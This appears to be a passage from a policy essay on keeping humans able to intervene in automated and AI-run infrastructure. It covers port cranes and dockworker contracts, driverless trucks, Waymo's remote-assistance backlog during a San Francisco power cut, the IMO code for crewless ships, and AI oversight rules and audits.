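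The union expects automation to reduce jobs. According to S&P Global, Harold Daggett showed members a video in 2023 claiming that automation had eliminated about 600 dockworker jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, wrote in *The ILA's Fight Against Automation* that employers had promised thousands of jobs when they introduced semi-automated cranes at a new East Coast terminal in the early 2000s. Both sides' claims could be true, since automation can reduce the work per container while a growing port handles more containers.

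Independent evidence is less favourable to automation than the employers' figures. In 2023 the Center for Innovation in Transport in Barcelona found "no clear evidence" that automated terminals outperform conventional ones, CBS News reports. This is consistent with USMX's example, because a yard can stack containers more densely without loading ships any faster. A study described by Freight News found mixed productivity results from remote ship-to-shore cranes.

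Ports are also difficult to compare. gCaptain's *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify* reports that Dennis Daggett objects to a well-known efficiency ranking because it favours hubs that mainly move containers from ship to ship. US ports also have to serve trucks and trains.

USMX maintains that modern technology is "proven to improve worker safety" (USMX (2024)). The study in Freight News found little robust data showing an overall improvement. Moving people away from heavy machines removes some dangers, but mechanics still have to go near the cranes, and lashers still work among the containers. Without accident rates for comparable terminals, neither side can show whether keeping more people at the controls makes a port safer.

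### Do the protected jobs give people control?

The contract is meant to protect employment. In *A Message from ILA International Executive Vice President Dennis A. Daggett*, Daggett told members that the union had persuaded employers to "invest more in you than in robotics". But a protected job may not give the worker any useful control. During the negotiations, a terminal operator complained to LaRocco that the union wanted a dedicated person for each automated yard crane, which the operator said would not improve safety or efficiency. LaRocco wrote that this person would watch the crane work.

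A job like that would be a poor safeguard because of the limits on human attention that Bainbridge described. The final contract gives operators of new yard cranes more to do, since they must have control of the cargo's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane serves a ship or truck. This keeps them in the loop, and using the controls regularly should help them keep their skills.

One operator per crane also leaves more time to intervene. To illustrate with invented times, suppose a crane is lowering a container towards a badly parked truck and will hit it in eight seconds. An operator already guiding that crane might notice and stop it in three. A supervisor of 25 cranes might need two seconds to notice an alert, four to open the right camera view, three to understand the picture and one to press stop. After those ten seconds, the container would already have hit the truck unless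 the crane's own sensors had stopped it. Staffing can affect safety in this way even when the union negotiated it for other reasons.

The contract guarantees at least one operator per machine only while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number. The contract requires operator control for transfers to and from ships and trucks, but not for reshuffling containers inside the stacks. Article XI requires "necessary training", but does not specify how quickly an operator must be able to stop a crane or how people should practise for a failure.

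The article also does not distinguish AI from conventional automation. Its procedure covers software as well as equipment, so AI that planned the yard or guided a crane would have to go through it. The negotiators would have to decide how many people to assign to the AI, but the contract does not require them to check whether those people could detect its mistakes.

The contract's rules on inspection and repair give union workers some of their clearest powers to intervene, because these workers have access to the equipment, specific criteria for judging it and the authority to stop its use. Workers who find major damage to a container can take it out of service under criteria that include safety and structural soundness. The carrier can overrule them, but if the grievance process finds that the container needed repair, the carrier pays $1,000, or $2,000 for a wilful violation. Terminals must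 not reload a damaged chassis, the wheeled frame that carries a container behind a truck, until it is repaired.

### The dispute over cranes in Virginia

The contract binds the employers who signed it, and the owner of the machines may not be one of them. In April 2025 ILA members found semi-automated yard cranes going up at Norfolk International Terminals in Virginia, and the union said it had received no notice. The terminal's operating company replied that the state port authority had bought the cranes, according to Virginia Mercury's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). The authority had created that company because Virginia law bars state agencies from bargaining with unions.

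In 2023, the port announced the purchase of 36 automated stacking cranes for $150 million. LaRocco reported that the purchase required both sides' approval under the previous contract, which is a further argument in the port's favour. The cranes that union members found may have been part of that order.

The ILA sued the port authority and its chief executive. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but left the union free to refile it (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). The judge acknowledged the union's account of the installation, though courts normally assume at this stage that a complaint's factual claims are true. A joint committee of the union and employers had already dealt with the Virginia dispute during two days of meetings in December 2025. The ILA's *2025 Year In Review* says the committee did what was right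 for both sides but does not give the terms.

Six more yard cranes arrived for the disputed berth in November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). Once a port has bought and installed such expensive equipment, a union has less chance of changing the design and may only be able to negotiate over who operates the equipment.

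Under the contract, a terminal must pay $10,000 a day if an independent audit finds that it has introduced technology in violation of Article XI. That comes to $3.65 million a year, less than the average price of one of Virginia's 36 cranes. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour despite the contract's general ban on strikes, which is a greater threat than the fine.

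### Stopping a whole port

Workers can stop even a highly automated terminal by striking. In October 2026 about 250 watchmen, who check credentials and patrol the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, authorised a strike. They made up about 2% of the union workforce there, but employers expected other members to honour their picket lines, according to PortNews' *250 watchmen authorise strike at busiest US container port complex*. The affected sites included Long Beach Container Terminal and Pier 400, two of the three terminals that CBS News describes as fully automated.

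The watchmen and employers reached a tentative agreement on 21 November in their dispute over a new labour contract, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). Employers had offered higher pay and better pensions.

A strike can influence which machines a port buys and how many people operate them, but it takes days or weeks to organise, so it can't stop a crane that is about to drop a container. The watchmen had this influence only because thousands of other workers were expected to stop work with them. A terminal with fewer workers would be easier to keep running during a strike.

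## Driverless trucks, crewless ships and remote help

When something goes wrong, a driverless truck may be hundreds of miles from any of its owner's employees, whereas a port's operators and mechanics are close to its cranes. Aurora, which hauls freight across Texas and other southern states in driverless trucks, relies on the truck to stop itself safely. Some driverless vehicles can also request remote assistance, which is help from a person at a distance. One person can help many vehicles, just as one operator may be allowed to run several reactors, but only if the vehicles don't all need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left some of Waymo's driverless cars waiting in traffic for responses to their requests.

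### What an Aurora truck does by itself

Aurora's self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, uses AI to steer, brake and respond to traffic. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, the company's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote that the system is responsible for every driving task, including pulling over to a safe place if necessary. Nobody has to approve a lane change or a stop, so no human is in the loop while the truck is moving.

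People make the larger decisions before a trip, including which routes the trucks may take and in what conditions. The first version of Aurora's software drove only between Dallas and Houston in daylight, and later versions added night driving and longer routes (Jacobs, *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*). Aurora checks each extension against its safety case, which is structured evidence that the trucks are acceptably safe (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

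People also still drive part of the way. McLane, a food distributor, uses Aurora's driverless trucks between its distribution centres and human drivers for deliveries to customers, according to FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas*. Those drivers could take over some of the work if the driverless trucks stopped running, but they would be slower on long routes. An Aurora truck covers the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours. US rules let a person drive for at most 11 hours before a 10-hour rest, so a driver working alone would need more than 25 hours.

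Steering a truck remotely at highway speed would be risky. If a remote worker took ten seconds to understand the camera pictures and respond, a truck going 65 miles an hour would travel about 290 metres, and a poor connection would add to the delay. Aurora leaves all the driving to the truck, so its remote staff do not steer or brake. Remote workers are better suited to slower problems, such as finding a way around a closed road or arranging a repair.

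### Stopping on the shoulder

To stop safely, the truck has to detect the fault, find a suitable place, steer and brake until it gets there, and warn other drivers. It must do this even if the fault affects the steering or the brakes. Roush, the company that fits Aurora's equipment to new trucks, therefore installs backup systems that can take over when the main ones fail.

US rules require a truck driver to place warning triangles around a stopped truck, which is impossible if nobody is on board. By late October 2026, the federal truck safety agency had agreed to let driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Aurora says the beacons are likely to be at least as safe. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which publishes Land Line and whose members could lose work to driverless trucks,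 opposed the exemption. The Truck Safety Coalition also opposed it, complaining that the agency had very little information to go on. Unlike a beacon on the cab, a triangle can be placed before a bend so that drivers see it before they see the truck, but someone has to walk along the highway to put it there.

A broken-down truck still needs a person to come and repair it. On some trips, a member of Aurora's roadside assistance team rides in the rear seat to provide this help. Aurora stresses that this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

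### The observer in the driver's seat

Aurora launched its driverless service in April 2025 and put a person back in the driver's seat less than three weeks later (Axios, *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, 2025). PACCAR, which made the trucks, had requested this because some of their parts were prototypes. An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips. Aurora's CEO, Chris Urmson, argued that the trucks did not need anyone in front, citing 2.7 million tests, but agreed to the request.

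Accounts differ on what the observer could do. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle, and an Aurora spokesperson told Lockridge's magazine that observers "could be in any seat". An observer in the driver's seat can presumably reach the brake but, with no duty to drive, may not be watching the road closely enough to use it in time, so this was a weak safeguard at best.

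Aurora also told the magazine that the request was not due to any safety or technical problem, which is hard to reconcile with Urmson's mention of prototype parts. Whatever its reasons, PACCAR had more influence over the service than the observer had over the truck, because Aurora depended on PACCAR's vehicles.

That influence weakened when Aurora found another supplier. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced a fleet of trucks made by International that would run without a "partner-requested observer". The trucks began carrying freight in July 2026 with the front seats empty.

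### Aurora's fleet in late 2026

Early in the year Aurora had only 30 trucks, 10 of them fully driverless. Its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June, and it had 10 driverless routes by July. The company had claimed a perfect safety record a few months earlier, at about 250,000 miles. Fatal truck crashes happen well under once every ten million miles, so neither distance is long enough to show whether Aurora's trucks cause fewer of them than human drivers do.

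On 28 October Aurora said that more than 20 new trucks were about to join its fleet and that it expected to be running 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Adding 180 trucks in the remaining nine weeks would require 20 a week from the start, a rate Aurora did not expect to reach until early December. The target therefore looks ambitious unless it includes many older trucks. Aurora has also said it expects to have 30,000 trucks on US highways by 2030, which would require a much larger support organisation.

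### Remote assistance as a queue

The number of people needed to answer requests from a fleet is roughly:

staff = number of vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send 2 requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. Those 2,000 requests take about 16.7 hours of work every hour, so the company needs 17 people, each looking after about 60 vehicles. If the number of requests rises tenfold, the company needs 167 people.

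Seventeen people is the bare minimum. Requests arrive unevenly, so some have to wait when several come in together, and a team that is busy 98% of the time has little chance to catch up. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others. For an ordinary day, it gives an average wait of about 80 seconds with 17 people and about 3 seconds with 20.

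In a tenfold surge of requests, the 1,000 vehicles would need 20,000 answers an hour to keep moving normally, but twenty people can give only 2,400. If every vehicle stops until it gets an answer, about 850 would be stopped within ten minutes. The queue would eventually stop growing because stopped vehicles don't send new requests. By then, each vehicle would wait more than 20 minutes for every three minutes of driving.

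A company could keep 150 more people on standby, but they would usually have nothing to do. It could also take vehicles off the road, answer each request faster or change the software so that it sends fewer requests. Answering once for the whole fleet would save the most work. If all the traffic lights in a district are out, one person could send that information to every vehicle there instead of having staff confirm it junction by junction.

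### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis use AI to drive, and remote staff answer questions when the software requests help. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go.

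The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that most trips under way had finished before that.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or staff. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken about 58 hours of work, or about six hours for ten people. The delays may therefore have come mainly from requests that arrived in bunches or took much longer than 30 seconds. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points to robotaxis blocking one another. Staff may have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if they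 deal with each car separately. If handling time in the 1,000-vehicle example rose to two minutes during the tenfold surge, the company would need 667 people instead of 167.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks. A single event could therefore be a shared cause of failure, increasing the need for remote help and making it harder to deliver. Axios warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

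At least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services in San Francisco, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One of those fires had started the power cut. Police and firefighters can call a Waymo hotline for help with a car, but the surge in requests delayed answers there too, so people at the scene who could see which car had to move still had to wait for Waymo's staff.

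### The response to the power cut

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a public hearing, where the company apologised. Both sides agreed that robotaxi companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled vehicles. The city could demand explanations, but California state agencies issue the permits for driverless cars.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's disruption in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). One such rule could require a company to show it can handle a surge before it expands its fleet.

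Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. Within days it was sending its cars an update with information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less delay. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

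The update should reduce the number of requests, which is much cheaper than hiring staff for a rare event. But it also removes a check, because a person confirming that a junction is clear might notice a fallen power line or a police officer directing traffic. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often staff used to correct them, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

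### A master for every crewless ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, after work that began with reviews of existing rules in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The code covers ships that a person steers from shore and ships that navigate by themselves, whether they use AI or conventional automation.

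The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to collect experience with it, start drafting a binding version in 2028 and adopt that version by July 2030. The binding rules would apply from 1 January 2032.

Under the code, whose full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), every ship should have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but must be on the ship if anyone else is on board. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

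The master is in the loop for planning, because the navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. During the voyage, the system can steer and avoid collisions by itself while people supervise. Where a ship depends on a remote operations centre, people there should be able to:

- see accurate information about the ship and tell when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for
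- override the navigation system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it
- lower the anchor in an emergency, if the ship can't do so automatically
- operate the ship's fire protection equipment
- transfer control to another location without losing it on the way

The override matters most when the navigation system makes a mistake and doesn't detect it. The override's controls are independent for the same reason that the emergency shutdown button in an oil platform's control centre is.

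People on shore can often override a crewless ship in time because ships are slow and the sea is usually open. A ship travelling at 12 knots takes 15 minutes to reach an obstacle three nautical miles ahead, while a truck at 65 miles an hour reaches an obstacle 200 metres ahead in about seven seconds. In a crowded harbour, however, a ship's remote master might also have only seconds to act.

If the connection to shore fails, the ship may need to enter a fallback state, a condition its designers chose and tested in advance. Depending on where the ship is, this could mean anchoring or holding position. The ship should avoid harming people, other vessels and the environment while it waits. Its communications should continue at full capacity after any single failure.

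The code allows one centre to operate several ships. Each ship needs its own document stating its minimum staff, and the national authorities that issue these documents must approve a joint plan for keeping watch. The authorities should consider emergencies as well as normal operation, and may need to review their approval if a centre adds even a second ship. If a storm endangered five ships at once, the centre would need enough people to take control of all five, so a company that plans only for the average number of requests would be unprepared.

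The code is less demanding about practice at sea. Remote operators must be at least as qualified as ship's officers, but national authorities may accept experience in a remote operations centre instead of time on a ship when they renew certificates. A master could therefore stay qualified for years without handling a ship from its own bridge. The code also calls for watch duties that keep people attentive, but leaves companies to work out how.

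### When the machine does not ask

| | Help that a machine requests | Intervention that a person imposes |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The software detects a problem it can't handle | A person notices a problem |
| Example | A Waymo car asks whether it can cross a dark junction | A ship's master overrides the navigation system |
| Main strength | One person can help many machines | It can correct a mistake the software has not detected |
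| Main weakness | The software may not detect its own mistake | Someone has to be watching or receive a warning from elsewhere |

Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one may drive on without sending a request, and adding staff makes no difference if they are never alerted to the problem.

Engineers can set the software to request help at a lower level of uncertainty, but this creates more work for the people who respond. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year that its software can't handle, and it fails to request help in 10 of them. A more cautious setting cuts these failures to 5 but triples requests, from 2 to 6 per vehicle per hour. The company then needs 50 people instead of 17 to respond, and they will spend nearly all their time on harmless cases. They may start approving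 requests without looking carefully, which would cancel some of the benefit.

The IMO's code also calls for systems that can detect when they are outside the conditions they were designed for, and for alerts when a critical system is about to reach that point. The master can intervene without waiting for an alert, but someone must still watch closely enough to know when to do so, which is the monitoring problem Bainbridge described.

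Waymo used both kinds of intervention in San Francisco. Its staff answered requests from individual cars, and then the company ordered the fleet to park. That order did not depend on any car recognising a problem, and it reduced the number of cars that could get stuck. Firefighters could only ask for a particular car to be moved, and they had to get through to Waymo first. A hotline whose staff do not also answer the cars would let firefighters get through during the next surge.

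## What laws require and what auditors check

The IMO's code for crewless ships is still voluntary. Lawmakers are only starting to write general rules for AI in infrastructure. In 2025 Montana's legislature considered requiring an off switch, but the law it passed requires only a written policy.

### How Montana dropped its off switch

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), Senator Daniel Zolnikov's SB 212, was mainly meant to limit the government's power to restrict how people own and use computers. As introduced, it also set out duties for any company that lets AI control critical infrastructure, but the version the legislature passed kept very little of them.

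| | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any based on machine learning | Only those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one |
| Return to human control | Required "within a reasonable amount of time" | Not required |
| Plan for running without the AI | Required | Not required |
| Annual review, and testing | Required | Not required |
| Risk management policy | Required, including the fallback plan | Required, but only after the company has deployed the system |

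The original wording had weaknesses too. A "reasonable" time might be an hour at a reservoir, but the Iberian grid collapsed in 84 seconds. The bill also made no one responsible for measuring how long a handover took. But it would have required companies to test whether they could operate without the AI.

The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that states were losing enthusiasm for regulating AI, partly because they feared falling behind China and partly because federal policy had changed under President Trump. Zolnikov complained that other states' rules made things "unfair to business". The most likely reason for the change is that an off-switch requirement did not fit easily into a bill meant to limit regulation, though MultiState quotes no legislator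 on this.

Montana's list of critical infrastructure has 22 categories, including power plants and water systems, but the act does not define "consequential decision." The act excludes AI that only does preparatory work for an assessment, so a tool that filters a dispatcher's alarms might not be covered. A control-room assistant built on a language model could also be exempt if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

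The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires covered companies to consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, when they write the policy. A plan prepared to meet federal requirements is enough. The act sets no deadline and does not require companies to show the policy to anyone.

The act could make it harder to require an off switch later. Montana's state agencies and towns can now restrict computing only if they have a "compelling government interest" and keep the restriction narrow. As introduced, the bill listed shutting down AI and returning a facility to human control as one such interest. The enacted version replaced that example with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a town could still defend an off-switch rule in court, but it could no longer cite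 the list for support.

Other states have not restored the requirement. The model *Right to Compute Act* from ALEC, which drafts bills for state legislators, does not even require a written policy and mentions such policies only as an example of a compelling interest. A New Hampshire bill to create a right to compute went to further study in 2026 and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Arizona passed a much narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting the computing people do at home.

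*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a five-point scale for rules on override and shutdown. A law scores 1 if it does not mention them, 3 if it defines them for only some critical situations, and 5 if it sets out documented, readily available mechanisms for every relevant situation. Montana's original bill might have scored 2, since it required the ability to disable AI without describing how, but the enacted law would score 1.

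### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act would score higher than either version. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI. In infrastructure, high-risk AI means AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble's examples are monitoring water pressure and controlling fire alarms in data centres. Chemical plants, ports and ships are not on the list, though EU product rules may cover some of their AI. The Act does not apply to conventional automation, such as the relays that spread the Iberian blackout.

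The supplier has to design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover most of the conditions for effective control, but Article 14 does not limit how long a stop may take. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could argue that a stop that always comes too late breaks the law.

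What counts as a safe state depends on the equipment. Stopping the AI in a grid control room is safe only if conventional controls or people can take over its work.

Suppliers of infrastructure AI will check their own compliance with the Act. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which also include areas such as education and employment, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Unless a water company insists on its own tests when it buys a system, an official investigating an accident could be the first outsider to try the stop function.

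None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review (2026) confirms that the later date applies to critical infrastructure and warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

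Many systems will be exempt even after that date. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A water company could therefore install an AI system in 2031 that never had to comply with Article 14. Suppliers that regularly retrain their models will have to decide when the changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

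The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI now counts if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience counts only if its failure would endanger people or property. Before the amendment, Modulos, which sells compliance software, wrote that the Act covered grid forecasting and load balancing if they influenced operational decisions. The supplier of a forecasting tool could now argue that the tool only improves efficiency. A regulator might reply that a bad forecast could leave the grid short of reserves. A tool like GridOptions would be hard to classify because it helps prevent overloads, but an operator and a second calculation check its plans.

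### Guidance from nine agencies

CISA and eight other agencies published more specific guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. According to its disclaimer, following the guidance is entirely voluntary.

The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If AI is changing the control logic, they recommend adding points where a person must give approval. Crossing a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant can trigger the request for approval. They also advise companies to set limits at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's performance falls too low.

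Suppose an AI system runs the pumps that fill a town's water tower. The tower normally holds 3 to 5 metres of water, and customers lose pressure below 1 metre. The water company could set these limits:

- Below 3 metres, the AI needs an operator's approval to change the pumps.
- Below 2 metres, or if two level gauges disagree, the old conventional controller takes over and the AI can only advise.
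- If the AI's forecasts of demand are wrong by more than 15% for a whole day, the conventional controller also takes over.

The limits have to leave operators enough time to respond to another failure. If the limit is 2 metres and the level falls by 2 centimetres a minute, it takes 50 minutes to drop to 1 metre. An operator who needs 30 minutes to discover that the conventional controller has failed too, and to start a pump by hand, would be in time. With a limit of 1.5 metres, the operator would have only 25 minutes.

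Limits that are too sensitive cause false alarms. The agencies advise companies to compare the number of false alarms from an AI system with the number of real faults. A system that checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them produces 50 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a week, operators will see about 350 false alarms for each real fault, and they may start to approve or dismiss requests without looking at them.

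The agencies also want companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in the log so that investigators can tell whether a command came from the AI, a person or another machine. An auditor could use a log like this to look for careless approvals. If an operator approved 200 recommendations in a month and spent less than five seconds on 190 of them, the operator probably did not check those 190 properly. However, the log can't show whether the operator would have approved a bad recommendation.

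Companies' safety and emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and companies should test the AI away from live equipment first. Auditors will have few standards to check this against. The agencies note that current technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### Inventories in New York and Connecticut

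On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The reports cover where and how utilities use AI and what type it is, such as machine learning or generative AI. Utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file the first ones. The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs. Officials described the effort as one of the first of its kind in the country.

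Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review in October. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, its level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved. Their list includes meters and maintenance technology in power plants. Tong argued that the state knows its utilities use AI, but not where, why or how. The review depends on the regulator opening an inquiry.

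An inventory can reveal risks that no single company would notice. If five utilities use the same vendor's software to forecast demand, one faulty update could give all five wrong forecasts on the same day. Reports every six months can also show when a system that used to advise operators starts issuing commands.

The list may omit AI that the utility does not know it has. CISA and its partners say that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and advise owners to require vendors to disclose it through their contracts. A utility that has not done this can unknowingly file an incomplete report.

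An inventory of AI systems shows where they are used but reveals much less about whether people can intervene. Suppose two utilities each report an AI system that recommends switching actions, with a human in the loop. Operators at the first have an hour to study each recommendation and reject 1 in 20. Operators at the second have two minutes and haven't rejected one for a year. The two inventory entries would be identical. An inventory of AI would also have missed the main problems in Spain, which involved conventional equipment.

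### Checklists and trials before deployment

Several organisations have written more detailed checks for electricity companies. Rana's *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* describes a framework of 111 controls, which are safeguards that an auditor can check. They cover 11 areas of risk and seven stages: govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover. The framework appeared as a preprint in April 2026. A paper the next month compared it with NERC CIP, the security standards for North America's high-voltage grid, to find gaps in how they deal with AI (Rana's *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*). Rana also offers consulting based on this research. Utilities could add the framework's checks to their existing audits because it refers to standards they already know.

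Other tools help utilities assess themselves. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* guides grid operators of all sizes through choosing uses for AI, identifying the risks and adding engineering controls. In *SAFERai*, the US electricity research institute EPRI is developing templates for the evidence a utility should have before it deploys AI.

A high score on a long checklist can hide a serious failure. A utility that met 108 of 111 controls would score 97%, but one of the three it missed might be the ability to switch the AI off. Auditors should treat a few abilities as essential whatever the total score. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that greater autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. A company can prove that its staff can do these things only by having them demonstrate it.

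The best time to first test whether operators can take over from an AI is before it has any authority. Operators are still running the process themselves, so their performance gives the company a baseline for later tests. If they cannot take over in a trial, the company can fix the problem or decide not to deploy the AI. Once the AI has been in charge for several years, the company may depend on it too much to stop using it.

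*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes such a process for automated buildings, power grids and traffic lights. Operators and community groups first discuss what could go wrong. The new controller then runs in shadow mode, calculating what it would do without controlling the equipment. Staff rehearse an emergency around a table, and the city has to approve the system before it goes live. Afterwards, a duty engineer can pause it for up to 4 hours, a city official for up to 72 hours and a civic board for up to 30 days. Each pause switches the system to a simpler mode that engineers have already tested.

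Mushkani tried the idea in simulations, including a power shortage in which a conventional controller had to cut off some customers. The comparison between customers with medical or accessibility needs and everyone else was:

disparity = (energy cut ÷ normal demand, for protected customers) ÷ (energy cut ÷ normal demand, for everyone else)

Under the ordinary controller, the disparity was 5.61, meaning protected customers lost more than five times as large a share of their electricity as other customers. The fallback lowered it to 0.69. The total cut stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours, but the protected customers' part fell from 49.7 megawatt-hours to 14.2. In another simulation, the fallback for traffic lights reduced the typical wait for pedestrians from 90 seconds to 56 and delayed vehicles by an average of 6 seconds.

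These results show what a well-designed fallback might achieve, though the data were synthetic and the ordinary power controller had a built-in bias against protected customers. The test did not measure whether people would use the fallback in time, because in the method Mushkani describes, software switches to it when a measurement crosses a limit.

### Timing an override

To measure reaction time, an auditor could introduce a fault in a simulator without warning and record how long the crew takes to make the equipment safe. The drill should use the real procedures for getting permission. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, and an auditor would have to include the time spent on those calls. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI can act faster than people can monitor, check and approve, so timing has to start at the AI's first wrong action instead of the first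 alarm.

An average response time can hide drills in which the crew was too slow. Suppose a tank overflows after 12 minutes, and a crew stops the flow in 8 minutes in 18 drills but takes 15 minutes in two others. The average is 8.7 minutes, but the tank would have overflowed in 1 drill out of 10.

A few successful drills do not prove much either. If a crew fails a share p of the time, the chance that it passes n drills in a row is:

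(1 − p)ⁿ

A crew that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row. HSE typically assumes that an operator responding to an alarm fails 1 time in 10. To be 95% confident that a crew fails less often than that, an auditor would need to see 29 successes without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 100 would take 299. No plant could stage that many live emergencies, so most of the evidence has to come from simulators.

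Some drills should include an AI system that is behaving strangely but correctly. Otherwise, crews can get a perfect score by stopping the system every time, a habit that would be expensive in a factory and possibly dangerous on a grid.

### Testing a surge

A crew that can take over one site may not be able to take over several at once. Suppose three operators supervise 12 pumping stations run by the same AI model, and a faulty update affects all of them. Each station needs an operator's full attention for 15 minutes, and each will run into trouble after 40. An operator can save only two stations in that time, so the three can save 6 of the 12. The company would need six operators to save them all.

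An auditor could find this out in an afternoon by simulating the failure of all 12 stations at once. The test should use the smallest crew the company allows, such as a holiday night shift. If the company plans to call people in from home, the auditor should call them and time how long they take to arrive. The auditor should also test the phones, because a power cut can disrupt mobile networks, as one did in San Francisco.

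Companies can reduce the number of people they need by updating sites one at a time, or by giving each station a conventional controller that can run it safely for a few hours. An auditor would then have to test those controllers as well.

### Running with the AI off

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which sets out a framework for companies that depend on AI, calls a fallback "fictional" if the company has let the manual process that the fallback relies on decay. A real fallback needs enough staff who can still do the work, and regular practice. If no fallback is possible, the framework recommends planning how to stop using the AI, or making it easier to replace the supplier.

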